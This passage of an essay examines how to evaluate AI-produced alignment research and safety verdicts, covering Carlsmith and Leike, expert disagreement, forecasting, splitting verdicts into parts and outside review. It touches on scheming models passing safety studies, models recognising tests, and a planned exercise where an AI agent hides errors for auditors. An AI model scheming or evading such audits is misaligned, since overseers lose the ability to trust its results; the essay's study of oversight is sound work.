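Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because his goal is more modest. He wants AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and thinks people can probably build these without major theoretical advances that nobody can test. Most of the work would be ordinary experiments, which people judge fairly well. The systems could then help with the questions that experiments don't settle.

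He also points out that people rarely judge work only by reading it. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. Similarly, someone who can't check an AI system's conclusion can study the system that produced it. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. Good results would be some evidence that the model also does well on problems that are too hard to check.

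Carlsmith suggests ways to test judgement. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results. They could also write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who miss the mistakes, and measure whether AI help lets them do better. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, including one in which an AI agent hides errors in a collection of papers and a separate team tries to find them. As with flaws planted in a model, the team would learn what share of such errors it misses.

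These tests would produce measurements where almost none exist now. But they all use questions with known answers, so applying their results to questions whose answers can't be checked would still rest on the shared assumption that the two kinds are alike, however many tests succeeded. Carlsmith partly recognises this, since he says the tests are hardest to run in subjects like philosophy and forecasting the distant future, which most resemble the alignment questions that worry him. The assumption is safest when the step from checked to unchecked problems is small, which is a good reason to hand over research gradually.

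TASTE raises a different problem for Carlsmith's bar of expert-level alignment research. He asks who gets to decide what meets that bar when experts disagree about existing work. If ten researchers agree with one another about proposals 53% of the time, a developer can't easily tell whether an AI system has reached their level of judgement.

He is somewhat reassured because companies that want AI to cure cancer or design products must also learn to evaluate work that has no simple score, so a great deal of money will go towards the problem. But the solutions may come too late for alignment, and failures in other fields usually do less harm.

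### Leike's workarounds

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike agrees that hard fuzzy tasks remain unsolved. His team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on them without much progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help models reason can't improve results on them. Fable 5 did better on research proposals when it reasoned longer, which is weak evidence that some fuzzy tasks do benefit.

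Leike doesn't think this has to stop AI systems from doing alignment research. If their taste in ideas is poor, developers can train them on examples of good taste, or let them try many ideas and keep the findings that turn out to be interesting. Developers can also have the systems repeat the most interesting experiments many times. People could also keep making these choices themselves, since decisions about taste take up very little of his team's research time.

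This argument is persuasive for choosing between proposals, since an AI system that runs a hundred small experiments can still make progress if ninety of them are wasted. It is less persuasive for an overall safety verdict. Repeating an experiment exposes a lucky result but not a false assumption, because every repetition relies on the same assumption. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance, since deciding to release a model might take only an afternoon.

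A reader's reply to Leike's essay adds that small decisions require judgement as well as big ones. An agent writing code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. If all the agents are copies of one model, they may all leave out the same thing. In human science, separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and the reader worries that a field run by copies of one model would lose this diversity and criticism. Using models from several companies might help, although these models learn from much of the same text.

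Leike's strongest point may be that people can still read and understand the work. While that lasts, a developer can compare the agents' judgement with human experts' and learn where it goes wrong. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that the experts have faults too. That is true, but an agent whose errors are no worse than an expert's would still leave the field better off than it is now, provided people didn't trust it more than they trust the expert.

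### Discussing without merging opinions

The Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, has experts make estimates, see feedback and estimate again. TASTE used a version of it. Asking for independent opinions first matters because researchers can't give them after hearing a colleague's. Keeping some of the group apart is also useful. If all four researchers had talked to one another, nobody would have been left to check whether discussion had improved their judgements or just made them more alike.

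Baig and colleagues used a model to sort the causes of 129 disagreements. About a third arose because someone misread the proposal, the text was confusing, or one researcher didn't know about earlier work. A few minutes of conversation can often clear these up. In another 21%, the researchers weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently. A funder can settle these disagreements by setting the weights in advance.

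Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Discussion reveals these disagreements but doesn't settle them. Baig and colleagues suggest asking researchers to judge only proposals in their own narrow field. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better discussion will be enough for the hardest tasks, since it can't correct an error that all the participants make.

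### Recording predictions

If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will work on a larger model, each can write down a probability before anyone runs the experiment. Over time, these predictions show whose expectations to trust, though not whether the project was worth doing. Someone who is right on only 12 of 25 predictions made with 80% confidence is almost certainly overconfident.

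Researchers can do the same with parts of a safety verdict. Nobody can score a claim that a particular model isn't scheming, but the people who make it usually hold other beliefs that can be checked sooner. They may expect the model to behave the same way when an auditor suppresses its awareness of being tested, or expect a certain rate of deception in the first month of use. OpenAI's researchers finalized forecasts of the second kind before GPT-5.4's results came in. A team whose smaller forecasts keep failing should lose confidence in its overall verdict, though a good record of forecasting common failures is only weak evidence about a rare and catastrophic one.

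### Splitting a verdict into parts

Splitting up a question like "Is this model safe to release?" helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The parts might be whether the tests gave the model a real chance to misbehave, whether it recognised them as tests, and how much we can infer about it from an experiment on a model organism. People can use evidence to answer the first and perhaps the second. The third still requires judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that a mistake there could invalidate the whole verdict.

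Anyone combining the answers into a verdict needs to know whether it depends on all of them being true or only one. Suppose a verdict requires four claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 81%. Other relationships between them could put it anywhere from 80% to 95%, so assuming independence is nearly the most cautious choice. The same assumption is reckless for five studies that each support the same conclusion, where only one needs to be right.

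Some mistakes are visible even when nobody knows the right answer. Cooper and colleagues check whether a model gives a higher probability to two things both being true than to one of them alone, since both can't be more likely than one. A developer can test its own experts the same way, by asking some of them how likely the model is to be scheming and, a week later, how likely it is to be scheming *and* to pass the next audit. If the second number is higher, they hadn't considered their first answer carefully.

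### Writing down what the evidence shares

A safety team can list its studies in a table, with a column for each assumption and a mark wherever a study depends on it. An assumption that every study depends on needs attention first, and the team should estimate the chance that it is false. If that chance is 5%, and a schemer would pass every study if the assumption were false, then more studies that depend on it can't reduce the chance of missing a schemer below 5%. The best next study is then one that doesn't need the assumption, even if it is less precise than the others.

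Bowkis and colleagues mention a more elaborate tool from safety engineering, the Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each claim's probability depends on the claims it rests on. Doubt about one assumption therefore carries through to every claim that depends on it. Neither the table nor the network can include an assumption that nobody has noticed, so it helps if someone who didn't work on the studies and would be pleased to find a gap checks the list.

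Outside reviewers have begun to do this for companies' verdicts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that surveys like Anthropic's rarely give well-calibrated answers. It also thought the argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. More survey responses would not have fixed the second problem, and METR could point it out only because Anthropic had written down its reasoning.
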